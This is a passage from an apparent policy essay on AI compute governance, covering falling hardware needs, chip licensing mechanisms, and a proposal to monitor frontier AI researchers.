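The last column is less encouraging, because by about 2030 a site that satellites often miss could produce an ability that took one of the world's largest data centres to produce in 2025. More efficient chips would shorten that time, because the same computing power would fit in a smaller building and use less electricity. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, which is about two years' progress at the usual rate.

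Better hardware controls may arrive too late to help much. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations or stop working without a current licence, so that governments could control chips without inspecting every building. Ansari reports an estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. Over those five and a half to eight years, the number of H100s needed to match 2025's largest site would fall from 300,000 to somewhere between 700 and 50. Many governments would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could switch off.

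For this reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI methods as well as the size of training runs. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Monitoring researchers would intrude on science far more than counting chips, and compliance would be harder to verify because people can develop ideas without buying anything. Without restrictions on research, limits on chips could probably keep outsiders from matching a new frontier ability for three to five years. A closed project could do a good deal of safety work in that time, provided the same limits held back the other large companies.
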